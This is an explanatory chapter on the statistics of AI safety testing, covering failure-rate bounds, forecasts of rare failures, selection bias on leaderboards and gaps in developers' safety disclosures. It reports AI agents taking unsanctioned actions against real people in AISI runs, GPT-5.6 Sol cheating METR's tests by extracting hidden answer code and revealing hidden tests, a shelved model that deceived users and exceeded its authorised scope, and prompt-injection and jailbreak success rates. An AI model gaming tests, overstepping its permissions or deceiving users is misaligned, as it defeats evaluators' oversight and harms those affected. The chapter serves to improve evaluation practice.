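
The ordinary standard error is zero when a test finds no failures, as the previous section explained, but a clean result still leaves room for a failure rate above zero. To find out how much, suppose that the true rate is *p* and ask how high it could be before *n* clean trials in a row became a one-in-twenty event:

(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives *p* ≈ 3 ÷ *n*

If a test produces no failures in n independent trials, the 95% upper bound on the true failure rate is about 3/n. After 300 trials with no failures, the true rate could still be about 1%. Below about 30 trials this approximation is rough, and the exact formula, 1 − 0.05^(1/n), is better. For 10 trials with no failures, the exact bound is 26%, while the approximation gives 30%.

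The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reports that attacks on Opus 5 as a browser agent succeeded in none of 129 test scenarios. If those scenarios were a random sample of the situations the agent will meet, the 95% upper bound on the share of situations where an attack succeeds would be 2.3%. Adding new scenarios would tighten that bound more than repeating the same 129.

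The bound also applies only to attacks and settings like those tested. VentureBeat reports that one attack on Claude Opus 4.6 failed in all 200 attempts in a restricted coding environment, which gives a bound of 1.5%. But when the model operated a graphical interface with extended reasoning and no extra safeguards, attackers succeeded 17.8% of the time on the first attempt and 78.6% of the time within 200 attempts.

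A statement that testers found nothing should include the number of trials. In its system card for Claude Opus 5.5, Anthropic writes that it has "not found evidence of a critical-severity jailbreak", meaning a way around the safeguards with very serious consequences. That result would be much stronger evidence that the safeguards work after 10,000 attempts by skilled attackers than after 100 by beginners.

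Even a tight bound can allow many failures once a product is widely used. Suppose a service handles a billion requests a day, and one in 10,000, or 100,000 a day, is the kind the developer tested. After 300 clean trials, the developer can't rule out 1,000 failures a day. It would need 300,000 clean trials to bring the bound down to one failure a day.

Angell and colleagues describe a model that receives a million requests a day and has a one-in-a-million chance of answering each one harmfully. It will produce an average of one harmful answer a day, but some days will have several and others none, so the chance of at least one on any given day is 63%.

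### Forecasting failures too rare to observe

Few developers can run millions of trials for every kind of harm, so researchers have looked for ways to estimate rare failures from smaller tests. A request can have a measurable chance of producing a harmful answer even if its first answer is harmless. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) estimates this chance for each request in a test, then examines how quickly the highest chance rises as the number of requests grows.

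If *Q*(*n*) is the failure rate that only one request in *n* exceeds, they find that for large *n*

−log(−log *Q*(*n*)) ≈ *c* + *d* × log *n*

This is a straight line, so they fit *c* and *d* to the ten worst requests and extend the line. Suppose *Q* is one in 10,000 at *n* = 100 and one in 1,000 at *n* = 1,000. The line predicts about one in 180 at *n* = 10,000 and one in 49 at *n* = 100,000. A developer would learn that a wide release will probably include requests that work fairly often, even though none in its test did.

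When Jones and colleagues used 900 requests to forecast the worst of 90,000, 86% of their forecasts for dangerous chemical and biological information were within a factor of ten of the true value. Across all their tests of the worst request, the forecasts underestimated the danger 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler statistical model. Most of these experiments measured the probability of one particular harmful sentence, which takes little compute but leaves out other ways of giving the same information. In a smaller experiment that sampled complete answers, 75% of the forecasts were right about whether the worst request would work more than half the time.

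The forecasts assume that future requests resemble those in the test. Jones and colleagues did not study attackers who adapt, and they tested deployments at most 1,000 times larger than the evaluation. Extending the forecasts to billions of requests may work, but that is hard to check.

Angell and colleagues instead estimate the failure rate of a single request directly. They create a less safe version of the model, sample its answers and weight each harmful one by how much less likely the original model was to write it. If half of the unsafe version's answers are harmful, and the original was on average 5,000 times less likely to write them, the original's failure rate is about one in 10,000. This technique, called importance sampling, needed 10 to 20 times fewer samples than ordinary testing. It requires access to the model's internals, so outside evaluators who can only send requests to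 a developer's servers cannot use it.

Yang, Mittal and colleagues (2026), in *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment*, used a related technique on events as rare as one in a billion. On the smaller of their two models, their estimates for events rarer than one in ten million were typically within a factor of about 16 of the truth in 95% of repeated runs, which is accurate enough to separate a one-in-a-million risk from a one-in-a-billion risk. But they chose artificial events whose true probabilities they could verify, and their larger model had only about 2.6 billion parameters.

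A precise estimate for one request may be a poor guide to another. Angell and colleagues found that innocent rewording could change the probability of a harmful answer by several orders of magnitude. Testers therefore need many different requests as well as good estimates for each. In a simulation by Feng and colleagues with a fixed total of 10,000 attempts, sending about 1,000 requests ten times each gave the best estimate of α.

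### Actions, runs and models

A headline result can depend heavily on what the evaluator counts, as it does in AISI's tests of July 2026, in which agents with internet access acted against real people and organisations. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) covers 122 runs of seven models and lists 19 unsanctioned actions. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of them, and GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two in a single run. The actions occurred in ten runs, so nine of those runs must have been Mythos 5's.

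| What one counts | Result |
|---|---|
| Unsanctioned actions | 19 |
| Runs with at least one such action | 10 of 122 (8%) |
| Mythos 5 runs with at least one | 9 of 43 (21%) |
| GPT-5.6 Sol runs with at least one | 1 of 35 (3%) |
| Models with at least one | 2 of 7 |

Axios reported the 19 actions. AISI also wrote, just as accurately, that the overwhelming majority of runs proceeded as intended. Dividing the 19 actions by the 122 runs would give 16%, about twice the share of runs that went wrong, because some runs contained several actions. AISI cautions that the 19 actions were not separate incidents and came mainly from one sustained line of activity by one agent.

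The 21% is the most relevant figure for someone deciding whether to use Mythos 5 in a similar test, but it is an unreliable estimate. One agent left accounts, files and instructions online that later agents found and used, so the runs were not independent. In some runs, a faulty prompt also led the agent to believe that it could solve the task only by going beyond its intended scope.

The other five models took no unsanctioned actions in 44 runs, about nine per model. Nine clean runs give an upper bound of 28% on the rate of such actions. That is higher than Mythos 5's rate, so the results don't show that any one of these models is safer than Mythos 5.

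### The attempt counts in system cards

Developers do not report attempts consistently. VentureBeat compared their published prompt-injection results in June 2026. Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4.8 gave success rates at 1, 10 and 100 attempts on one benchmark, and at 1 and 200 attempts for coding and computer use. OpenAI's system card for GPT-5.5 gave a single score. VentureBeat found no published injection results for Google's Gemini 3 models.

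OpenAI's later results for GPT-5.6 are averages per attempt. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* gives a success rate of 3.77% for attacks hidden in material that GPT-5.6 Sol processed. This figure isn't directly comparable with the 2.0% that Anthropic reported for Opus 5, because Anthropic's figure allows 15 attempts and the companies used different tests. On the benchmark in Anthropic's card, attackers succeeded against Sol within 15 attempts 20.0% of the time, ten times the rate for Opus 5. Sol's score comes from a competitor, so OpenAI's own result at 15 attempts would be useful.

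Anthropic's figures aren't always comparable with each other either. The 63% for Opus 4.5 is from a test that allowed 100 attempts and the 2.0% for Opus 5 is from one that allowed 15, so the difference between them overstates the improvement. A critic could also mislead readers by quoting the 63% without the number of attempts, as if most attacks on Opus 4.5 succeeded.

A single-attempt figure is the right one for estimating total failures across many users. If the test requests resemble real ones, the average failure rate multiplied by the number of requests gives the expected total, however unevenly the failures are spread. Feng and colleagues show that the average also gives the chance of at least one failure when each attempt uses a new random request. In the earlier example, where half the requests fail 2% of the time, 100 people who each send a random request have a 63% chance of at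 least one failure, compared with 43% for one person who picks a random request and repeats it 100 times.

The single-attempt figure also suits cases where an attacker gets only one chance, perhaps because a first failure triggers an investigation. When an attacker can easily retry and needs only one success, developers should report the success rate at several attempt counts, including one as large as a serious attacker could make. Unlike reporting only the best of several runs, this is not misleading as long as the number of attempts appears beside the result.

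## Choosing among several results

A developer often has several scores and reports only one. It may have tested several variants of a model, repeated a test, or analysed the same data in more than one way. The best score is the one most likely to have benefited from random error, so publishing only that score creates a bias, as in the earlier example of a team that published the best of five runs.

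### The size of the bias

Suppose a developer tests *N* variants that are in fact equally good, and each score has a standard error *s*. If the errors are independent and follow the normal distribution, then on average

best score = true value + *c* × *s*

The multiplier *c* is the average of the highest of *N* draws from a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1. The last column of the table uses an error of 10 points, which is realistic for a new model on the leaderboard described below.

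| Variants tested | *c* | Average overstatement if *s* is 10 points |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.56 | 6 |
| 5 | 1.16 | 12 |
| 10 | 1.54 | 15 |
| 27 | 2.00 | 20 |
| 50 | 2.25 | 22 |

The first few variants add most of the overstatement. Going from one variant to ten adds 15 points, while going from ten to 50 adds only seven. Using four times as much test data halves *s* and so halves the overstatement. The formula also applies to choosing the lowest score, so a critic who published the lowest of 27 scores would make the model look 20 points worse than it is.

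### *The Leaderboard Illusion*

The best-documented case involves Arena, then known as Chatbot Arena, a website that scores chatbots on user preference rather than safety. Users type a request, read answers from two anonymous models and vote for the better one. The site converts the votes into scores on a scale like the one used for chess players. If one model leads another by 20 points, users prefer it in about 53% of direct contests.

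Singh and colleagues (2025) reported in *The Leaderboard Illusion* that Meta tested 27 private variants on Arena before it released Llama 4, then made one model public, which ranked second on the leaderboard. Meta's total was 43 when they included Arena's separate leaderboard for models that process images. They also found ten private variants from Google and seven from Amazon. To find the private variants, they collected 5,864 contests between January and March 2025 and asked the anonymous models who had made them.

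Meta had also customised the Llama 4 model listed on Arena to appeal to users, according to a statement from Arena that the software developer Simon Willison (2025) reproduced on his blog. Arena said that Meta should have made this clearer, and then added the version that Meta had released for download.

Nobody outside Meta and Arena knows what the 27 variants scored, so Singh and colleagues ran their own experiment. They submitted two identical copies of a small model, Aya-Vision-8B, without telling Arena they were identical. The copies scored 1052 and 1069, with models from four other companies or laboratories between them.

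The 95% confidence intervals extended about 20 points either side of each score, so they overlapped heavily. Two identical models measured this imprecisely would differ by 17 points or more about a quarter of the time. A gap that size is therefore unsurprising, but it shows how a company could gain several places by submitting the same model twice and keeping the higher score. The researchers also submitted two different variants of a larger model, which scored 1097 and 1059, with nine models between them. Some of that gap may reflect a real difference in quality.

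They ran these tests through Cohere, a company whose own models compete on the leaderboard, so they had an interest in the outcome.

The paper's simulation is harder to rely on. A summary in one version of the paper gives a gain of about 100 points from testing ten variants, while the main text gives about 50 points from testing 20. These figures can't both describe the same simulation, because testing more variants can only raise the expected maximum. Arena objected that the original plot drew scores from bell curves whose spread the researchers had chosen arbitrarily, so the 100 points did not estimate anything on its site. The abstract of the version presented at NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, gives neither figure.

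### A better variant or a luckier score

Real variants are seldom equally good, and picking the best of them is an ordinary part of building a product. If the variants' true scores also follow a normal distribution, the highest scorer among 27 will tend to be both better and luckier than average. How much of its lead comes from each depends on how much the variants truly differ. The table again assumes a measurement error of 10 points.

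| Standard deviation of the variants' true scores | Winner's average lead over the family's mean | Part that is real | Part that is luck |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20 | 0 | 20 |
| 10 | 28 | 14 | 14 |
| 20 | 45 | 36 | 9 |

When the variants differ a lot, selection mostly finds a better model, and the published score is only slightly too high. When they are nearly the same, the top variant's lead is mostly luck. A gain of 50 points from choosing the best of 20 variants implies a total spread of about 27 points. If measurement error had a spread of only 10 points, about seven of the 50 points would be luck and the rest a real improvement.

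When the winner is tested again on fresh data, the real part of its lead should remain and the lucky part should disappear. A developer that picks the checkpoint with the fewest harmful answers is therefore probably making a sensible choice, but it should publish the rate of harmful answers from a new test of that checkpoint.

### Arena's reply and its later rules

Arena's main defence was that its scores keep changing as new users vote, so an advantage gained by luck would not last. It estimated that testing 50 variants would add about 11 points to a score based on 3,000 votes, and that this advantage would fall to zero as votes accumulated. It also argued that a good benchmark should help companies find their best model.

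The estimate of 11 points fits the formula above if the error is about five points, so the two sides disagree more about the size of the effect than about whether it exists. How fast the effect fades depends on how Arena treats the early votes. If Arena keeps them in the total, a score that is 20 points too high after 2,000 votes will be 10 points too high after 4,000 and two points too high after 20,000. A company announcing a new model benefits from the score at launch, when the overstatement is largest.

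Arena had also pointed out that it publishes a score only for the model a company releases. Willison replied that this does not address the main problem, because a company can still test dozens of variants, release the one with the highest score and leave the others' scores unpublished.

Arena said that its testing policy had been public since March 2024 and let any company test as many variants as capacity allowed. Singh and colleagues had found no private models from academic laboratories, and inferred that only some developers knew they could test models privately. Private testing was common. *Celebrating Community Impact*, which Arena published when it was called LMArena, counted more than 300 pre-release tests and more than 400 public models.

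Arena promised that if it had tested more than ten models in parallel before a release, it would mark the released model's score as provisional until the model had received 2,000 fresh votes. The rules in Arena's *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation* (2026), dated 30 April, are broader, because they apply the label "preliminary" to any publicly released model that Arena first tested anonymously, but vaguer, because they require only "enough" fresh votes. A company that wants a score at launch for a model with early public access must also confirm in writing that it will release the identical model.

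Companies can still test several variants and withdraw unreleased ones. The rules don't require a company to disclose how many variants it tried, so they address the inflated score more than the missing information.

### When nobody knows how many variants there were

An outsider who doesn't know how many hidden variants there were can't tell how much to subtract from a score. In *How Sensitive Are LLM Leaderboard Claims to Hidden Model Selection?*, Yang and Chen (2026) instead calculated how many hidden variants it would take for a published lead to stop being good evidence that the company's model was better than its rival's.

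The correction for choosing among several variants depends on how similar they are. Variants trained from the same base model tend to fail the same questions, so on one fixed test, chance tends to raise or lower their scores together. If 27 models gave identical answers, they would get the same score, and choosing among them would gain nothing. Under a range of assumptions about similarity, Yang and Chen found that 27 related variants need the same correction as between five and 19 independent ones. In a one-sided test at the usual 5% level, the lead must be about 1.6 standard errors for a single variant and roughly 2.3 to 2.8 for 27 related ones.

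The similarity between model variants is easy to overestimate. In one family of models, the correlation between variants was 0.90 across all questions but only 0.46 for the average score that determined the ranking. That average gave equal weight to a maths test with 1,319 questions and a general-knowledge test with 14,042. The maths test produced 91% of the random variation in the average, and the variants were much less alike on it. Luck could have a similar effect on a safety score that averages large and small tests. The correlation also depends on what one treats as random. It rose to 0.92 when Yang and Chen resampled whole subjects within the knowledge test instead of single questions.

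They examined 394 claims that one model was better than the next on the Open LLM Leaderboard, which ranks models by their scores on fixed tests. Only three of the leads were large enough to count as evidence, even assuming no one had selected among results. One of those three, the lead of the third-placed model, would no longer count if its developer had tried three variants. On a later version of the leaderboard, a lead of 3.01 standard errors still counted after every correction they showed. Random error alone therefore made the order of most neighbouring models unreliable, and hidden selection mattered only for the few leads that would otherwise have counted as evidence.

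### Testing until the model passes

Safety tests often end in a pass or a fail, so a developer with a borderline model has a reason to repeat them. No case of repeated safety testing is as well documented as Meta's testing of 27 variants, so the examples here show what could happen but can't be used to estimate how often it does.

Suppose a developer may release the earlier model, which answers 10% of harmful requests, only if it answers at most seven out of 100 in a test. The model should fail, but by chance it will pass about 20% of the time. If the developer repeats the test with fresh requests, the chance of at least one pass is 36% after two tries, 67% after five and 89% after ten. The arithmetic is the same as for an attacker who keeps retrying, except that here the developer needs only one success.

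The team might have a good reason for each repeat, such as a broken tool. But teams look harder for faults after a bad result than after a good one, so they repeat only the tests the model failed. Automatically retesting once after a failure would raise this model's chance of passing from 20% to 36%.

A critic can exploit the same rule. A model that answers only 5% of harmful requests should pass, but it will fail about 13% of the time. A critic who runs the test five times has about an even chance of getting at least one failure to publish.

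Pooling the runs removes most of the problem. If the team counted all 500 requests from the five runs and kept the limit at 7%, the model with a true rate of 10% would pass only about 1% of the time. With a single test of 1,000 requests, it would pass less than once in 1,000 tries, so even five attempts would rarely produce a pass.

Stopping early can undo the benefit of a large test. Suppose the team plans to send 500 requests but checks the results after every 100, and stops as soon as the rate of harmful answers is 7% or lower. The model would then pass about 24% of the time instead of 1%. Most of the extra passes come from the first check, when there is little data and luck matters most. The published result, perhaps seven harmful answers in 100 requests, looks like that of an ordinary small test because it doesn't show that the team would have continued if the count had been eight. A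 team can safely check early if it requires a much lower rate at the early checks than at the end.

According to Arena's *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation*, once Arena starts testing a model that is already public, it can't pause or end the test, and it releases the score on completion. Arena tests an unreleased model until the score stabilises or the company withdraws the model, so a company that sees a disappointing trend can leave before there is a final score. A developer that runs a safety test alone has no rule against stopping early unless it adopts one.

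### Repairing a model against the test it must pass

A developer should repair a model that fails a safety test, but using the same test to decide whether the repair worked creates a problem.

Suppose the model gives harmful answers to 10 of the 100 test requests. The developer trains it on examples that resemble those ten, and on the next run it refuses nine of them, so its measured rate of harmful answers falls to 1%. A reader who sees the 1% can't tell whether the training taught the model a general lesson, which would also lower its rate on new requests, or only taught it to recognise these requests. In the second case, the rate on new requests may still be close to 10%.

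Repairing a model in response to its benchmark results differs from retesting an unchanged model. A larger test or an average over many runs won't correct the score, because the model really does refuse the requests it was repaired to refuse every time. A statistician can't correct the score by counting the rounds of repair either, because Yang and Chen's calculation covers a fixed set of variants and excludes those that a developer builds in response to its results on the benchmark.

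Singh and colleagues measured something close to this effect, again for user preference. They trained a model on mixtures with 0%, 30% and 70% Arena data, keeping the total amount of training constant. The Arena data raised the model's win rate on ArenaHard, a test built from the same kind of requests, by up to 112% in relative terms, but did little for other tasks they examined. Arena objected that ArenaHard is a fixed set of 500 requests with an AI judge and does not represent its live leaderboard. This objection weakens the result as a criticism of Arena, but the result is still relevant to safety testing, where fixed requests and AI judges are common.

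Private testing can also supply prompts for training. With three variants on Arena instead of one, the researchers could collect 19.4% of prompts, up from 5.9%.

The usual solution is to divide the requests into two parts before any repairs begin. The developer can study and train against one part as often as it likes, then use the other part once, on the repaired model. If the model fails and the developer studies those failures to make further repairs, it needs new requests for the next test. Some tests take experts weeks to write, which is one reason a developer might reuse an old test even when it knows the risk. Apollo's warning about repairs during training, described in the section on checkpoints, concerns the same problem spread over months and many informal checks.

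### Choices made after the data are in

A developer can test one model once and still have several results to choose from. Suppose the team must decide whether to count unreadable answers as failures, whether to drop runs that reached the token limit, and which of two judges to trust. These decisions allow eight possible analyses, and each decision can change the score, as earlier sections showed. Because all eight analyses use the same answers, they share most of their random error, so picking the best one will usually improve the reported result less than picking the best of eight separate tests would. But the decisions can also change what the score measures, which can shift it by much more than random error does.

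The team can introduce bias without calculating all eight. It may make each decision only once, but after seeing the scores, and find the argument for the option that gives the result it prefers slightly more convincing. If the answers had been different, it would have found the opposite argument convincing. Writing the decisions down before seeing the scores prevents this, as a later section explains.

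METR (2026) had this problem to an unusual degree when it tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June. It wanted to estimate the model's 50% time horizon, which is how long a skilled person would need for tasks that the model completes half the time. But Sol cheated more often than any public model METR had tested with the same software. In one task, it extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. In others, it put code in its intermediate submissions to reveal the hidden tests.

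| How METR treated cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| As failure (its standard rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Left out of the data | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As success | Over 270 hours | Not given |

The highest estimate is at least 24 times the lowest, although all three come from the same runs. Counting cheating as failure follows the task's rules, but it may understate the ability of a model that could have solved the task honestly. Counting it as success credits the model with work it did not do. Excluding the runs with cheating removed all the data for several of the most informative long tasks, which explains the very wide interval. The intervals account for random error under one rule but not for uncertainty about which rule to use.

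METR published all three estimates and considered none of them a robust measurement. It picked 11.3 hours by following a standard rule it had before it saw the results, not because the number was reassuring. Still, this was the lowest of the three. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* points out that 11.3 hours would put Sol roughly level with Claude Opus 4.6 and behind Claude Mythos, while 270 hours is nearly seven working weeks. A developer could have quoted 11.3 hours to avoid new restrictions or 270 hours to impress customers.

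METR instead cited other benchmark scores that OpenAI had shared and the long-term trend in AI abilities to conclude that Sol could not fully automate AI research. This is reasonable when a measurement fails, but the conclusion then depends partly on the developer's own figures and on the assumption that progress had not suddenly accelerated.

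## Which results are published, and what silence tells the reader

Whoever runs a safety test usually also decides whether to release the result, and a reader who finds no result has to guess why. If METR had published only one of its three estimates for GPT-5.6 Sol, readers would not have known how much the estimate depended on the scoring rule.

### Why a result may be missing

When a test result is missing, the developer may never have run the test, or may have run it and not published the result. A developer may also publish a result only after people have started using the model, or publish a summary too vague to check.

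On launch day, a test that was never run, a withheld result, a late result and a vague summary can look alike, but they mean different things. If nobody ran the test, the reader knows no more about the model than before. If the developer is withholding a result, the reader has some reason to suspect that it was bad. A late result may be sound, but customers and regulators will have made their first decisions without it. With a vague summary, the developer gets credit for testing, but readers don't have enough detail to dispute the conclusion.

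The documentation for DeepSeek's V3.2, released in December 2025, does not mention any safety tests. Transformer's *The problem with DeepSeek* pointed out that the company might have run some and chosen not to share them, and that outsiders had no way to know. According to Arab48's *فجوة إفصاح في اختبارات سلامة الذكاء الاصطناعي بالصين* (2026), DeepSeek states in a general document that it carries out safety evaluations and simulated attacks, but this does not show how any particular version performed. The gap matters more for V3.2 than for a model that runs only on its developer's servers. Anyone can download V3.2 and remove its safeguards, so DeepSeek could not recall it if a later test went badly.

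Published results can be vague. A developer may report that a model stayed below a danger threshold without giving a number for the threshold. The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for stricter control of AI, found in its *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* that the frameworks of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI sometimes lack quantitative thresholds, which makes such reports possible. A developer may also cite outside testers without naming them. Zvi Mowshowitz complained that Google did this with Gemini 3, and argued that named testers could at least confirm the basic facts on the day of release.

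Evaluators also sometimes publish results without naming the models. In July 2025, CAICT, a Chinese government research institute, published safety evaluations of 15 models from three companies. ChinAI's *CAICT launches 2026 AI Safety Evaluations* reports that CAICT's tests have found high risks in Chinese models, but that most of the published results are anonymous. Readers of the anonymous results learn that a problem exists but can't tell which models to avoid.

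### Late and missing system cards

Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro in March 2025 without a model card. At a summit in Seoul the year before, it had promised to disclose its models' capabilities and risk assessments. A spokesperson told Fortune (2025) on 2 April that Google had tested the model before release and that a report was "forthcoming". Google published a short model card in mid-April, about three weeks after the launch.

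xAI had made the same commitment in Seoul, and it released Grok 4 in July 2025 without a card. Dan Hendrycks, who advises the company on safety, denied that it had done no safety testing. As Fortune reported, he said that xAI had tested the model for dangerous capabilities, but he gave no results. The company published a card in August, about six weeks after the launch. For the first weeks, then, outsiders could not tell whether either company had a report on the way or was hiding a bad result.

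In 2026, OpenAI published safety documents for its main models on launch day. Its *GPT-5.4 Thinking System Card* (2026) is dated 5 March, the day the model launched. Its *Safety overview* (2026) for GPT-6 Astra also appeared on launch day, 3 September, and disclosed in its opening lines that Astra was the company's first model to reach the Critical level for cybersecurity. Google DeepMind's timing is harder to check. Its *Gemini 3.1 Pro Model Card* (2026) gives only February as its publication date, and its *Gemini 3.5 Flash Model Card* (2026) gives only May, so readers can't tell from these dates whether either card came out before its model or two weeks after it.

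OpenAI's clearest gap in 2026 was GPT-5.4 Pro, which it released on the same day as GPT-5.4 Thinking but without a system card of its own. The LessWrong post *The current SOTA model was released without safety evals* argued that Pro was probably the best model in the world for many tasks relevant to catastrophic risk, including biological research and hacking. The post's title overstates the evidence, since the missing card does not prove that OpenAI ran no tests. A later edit to the post noted that OpenAI's Pro models had lacked cards since at least o3-pro in 2025.

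In the card for its next model, GPT-5.5, OpenAI (2026) explains that it generally treats that model's results as "strong proxies" for GPT-5.5 Pro's, because Pro is the same underlying model with a setting that lets it use more computing power on each answer. It tested Pro separately where it judged that the setting could materially change the risk. It did no separate testing of the Pro version of GPT-5, having decided that the results for the ordinary version were close enough.

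Whether one model's results can stand in for another's depends on which is stronger. Google's card for Gemini 3.5 Audio, dated 26 August 2026, reports no separate tests for the most severe dangers (Google DeepMind, 2026). It relies instead on results from Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3.7 Flash, Google's most generally capable models at the time, neither of which reached a danger level in the company's framework. If the strongest models cannot do something dangerous, a weaker related model probably can't either. OpenAI infers in the opposite direction, from the weaker ordinary version to the stronger Pro. Extra computing power can raise scores on dangerous tasks, as earlier sections described, so a reassuring result for the ordinary version is weaker evidence that Pro is safe.

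A system card published on time can still leave out a great deal. Mowshowitz wrote in *GPT 5.5* that OpenAI's card for that model was thin compared with Anthropic's, and that he was not confident its tests would detect a new alignment problem. But he also found unfavourable results in it. GPT-5.5 pretended to be human and gave overconfident answers more often than its predecessor. OpenAI published these figures even though it suspected that false positives might explain the increase and still planned to investigate.

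### What the audits counted

In October 2026, the research firm SemiAnalysis reported how often Chinese developers publish safety results. It examined 857 models that nine companies, including Alibaba, ByteDance and DeepSeek, released between 2021 and 15 September 2026. The Indian Express reports the main findings:

| Finding | Releases | Share |
|---|---|---|
| A published safety result for that particular model | 31 | 3.6% |
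| Such a result at or before launch | 9 | 1.1% |
| No safety disclosure found | 813 | 94.9% |

A disclosure counted only if it gave a figure or a substantive conclusion about a named model, for example on harmful output, privacy or dangerous capabilities. A general claim that a model had been safety-trained did not count, which may explain the 13 releases that fall into neither the first group nor the last. SemiAnalysis searched model cards, launch notes and technical reports, and cautioned that not finding a result in them does not prove that the company ran no test.

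The 3.6% depends heavily on what SemiAnalysis counted as a release. According to Arab48, the sample included 116 research models as well as 741 meant for products, and SemiAnalysis did not apply a main model's results to its other sizes and versions. A company that released one model in eight sizes and tested only the largest would score 12.5%. SemiAnalysis warned against ranking the companies by their percentages for this reason. The period also begins in 2021, when safety reports were rare everywhere, so the average may understate what these companies publish now.

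SemiAnalysis gave no comparable figure for American developers. Their share would probably be higher, because they have published cards for many of their main models, but the same counting rule would lower it too. GPT-5.4 Pro, for example, would count as a release without a result. The audit also found that none of the major Chinese developers had released a leading text model with published tests covering cyber, biological and loss-of-control risks, and this finding doesn't depend on how sizes and versions are counted.

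Outsiders can fill some of these gaps. CAISI, the US government's centre for testing AI, evaluated GLM-5.2, an open model from the Chinese company Z.AI. The model's safeguards blocked fewer sensitive biological questions than those of the American models it was compared with, but it appeared more resistant to jailbreaks than the other open Chinese models CAISI had tested. A rival government has an interest in finding fault with Chinese models, so the favourable finding is some evidence that CAISI reported what it found.

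In *Evaluation Cards*, Reuel, Chim and colleagues (2026) examined how much a reader can do with results once they are public. They gathered about 102,000 results for 5,816 models on 635 benchmarks, mostly from a shared repository of evaluation data contributed by researchers. For 98.2% of model-benchmark pairs, only one party had reported a result, so there was no other party's result to compare it with. Of the results, grouped by model, benchmark and measure, 96.5% lacked at least one basic setting needed to repeat the test, such as the temperature or the prompt template.

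Where developers and outsiders had reported the same thing, developers had filled in none of the required settings and outsiders had filled in 16.6%. Some of the gap may come from the repository, because settings described in a paper's appendix may not have been copied into the record. The collection covers benchmarks of every kind, so the figures describe AI evaluation in general and may not hold for safety tests.

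When more than one organisation had reported the same measure, their scores differed by more than the study's 5% threshold in 51.9% of cases. Different prompts and token limits can easily move a score that far in either direction, so this does not mean that half of all developers exaggerate. With the settings missing, nobody can tell whether they caused the differences.

An earlier audit, *Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?* (Reuel, Ghosh and colleagues, 2025), examined reporting on seven kinds of impact, including bias, privacy violations and environmental harm. It scored 186 reports that developers published with their models and 183 sources that appeared after release. The developers' reports were sparse and often superficial, and their coverage of bias and environmental impact declined over time. Independent researchers covered bias, harmful content and unequal performance more broadly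 and rigorously.

The audit's method probably exaggerates that contrast. The team looked at official releases of every quality but generally kept only independent papers that had passed peer review. Weak independent work was therefore less likely to enter the comparison than weak developer reports. The finding about decline does not have this problem, because it compares developers with their own past.

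The team also interviewed developers, who said they tend to give such disclosures low priority unless they help sell the product or satisfy a regulator. Much of the silence may therefore mean that the work was never done because nobody asked for it, rather than that the results were bad. Independent researchers cannot fill all of these gaps, since only the developer knows how much it spent on training or who moderated its data.

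### Evidence that developers report accurately

The research organisation Epoch AI compared published scores on GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult science questions, with scores from its own tests. It used the best model it had tested from each of eight developers.

| Model | Published score | Epoch's score | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 85.7 | 84.5 | +1.2 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 74.9 | 73.2 | +1.7 |
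| DeepSeek R1 | 71.5 | 71.7 | −0.2 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 69.8 | 67.0 | +2.8 |
| Grok 4 | 87.5 | 87.0 | +0.5 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 86.4 | 84.8 | +1.6 |
| Qwen 3 | 71.1 | 70.7 | +0.4 |
| Mistral Large | 48.6 | 51.3 | −2.7 |

None of the differences between the published and independent scores is statistically significant, and Epoch concludes that systematic overstatement is rare. This is good evidence against large exaggerations. Even Meta, which had tested 27 variants of Llama 4 on Arena, published a GPQA score close to the independent one.

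Epoch's test could have missed smaller exaggerations. Its standard errors are two to three points, so it would flag only gaps of at least about four to six points for any one model. Those errors probably come mostly from variation between questions, which matters little here because both scores in each comparison came from the same questions. Mistral had not published a score, so Epoch used one from an outside evaluator that Mistral had endorsed. Of the seven scores that developers reported themselves, six were higher than Epoch's, and the average difference was 1.1 points. If each score had been equally likely to fall above or below Epoch's, six or more of the seven would have been higher about 6% of the time.

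Honest reporting is also easy to enforce on GPQA, because other researchers can get the questions and developers know that somebody will rerun them. The comparison is weak evidence about tests that only the developer can run, and it is no evidence about results that developers chose not to publish.

OpenAI's handling of its next models is better evidence on that question. On 7 August 2026, nearly four weeks before launching Astra, OpenAI disclosed that it could not rule out "critical" cyber capabilities in the model (Axios, *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities*, 2026). A company that hides every alarming result would not have done this. But a high hacking score also makes the product look powerful, so this kind of bad news is easier to publish than most.

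OpenAI's decision to withhold GPT-6.1 Astra is harder to explain as advertising. The company had planned to release the model in October but confirmed on 28 September that it would not, because the model fell short on staying within its authorised scope and on telling users truthfully what it had done. In CBS News' *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns*, OpenAI's head of safety systems, Saachi Jain, described a trade-off in which a model that stops whenever it lacks permission may also give up too easily, and said GPT-6.1 Astra was less "lazy" than earlier models. In *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*, Rai (2026) cites a Wall Street Journal report that the model behaved deceptively more often than its predecessor.

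OpenAI did disclose a bad result about its newest model, though not entirely voluntarily. TheWrap's *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'* notes that OpenAI confirmed the decision after the Journal had broken the story earlier that day. The company might have announced it anyway, since customers were expecting a new model. Its statement gave no rates of deception, number of tests or threshold, so outsiders know that the model failed but not by how much.

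The episode also shows a gap in the public record that would exist even if everyone were honest. OpenAI publishes its system cards on its *Deployment safety* page, which covers how deployed models perform in evaluations. Developers generally write a card when they release a model, so a model that fails badly enough to be shelved may never get one. Anyone who uses system cards to study how often models fail safety tests will therefore see mostly models that passed.

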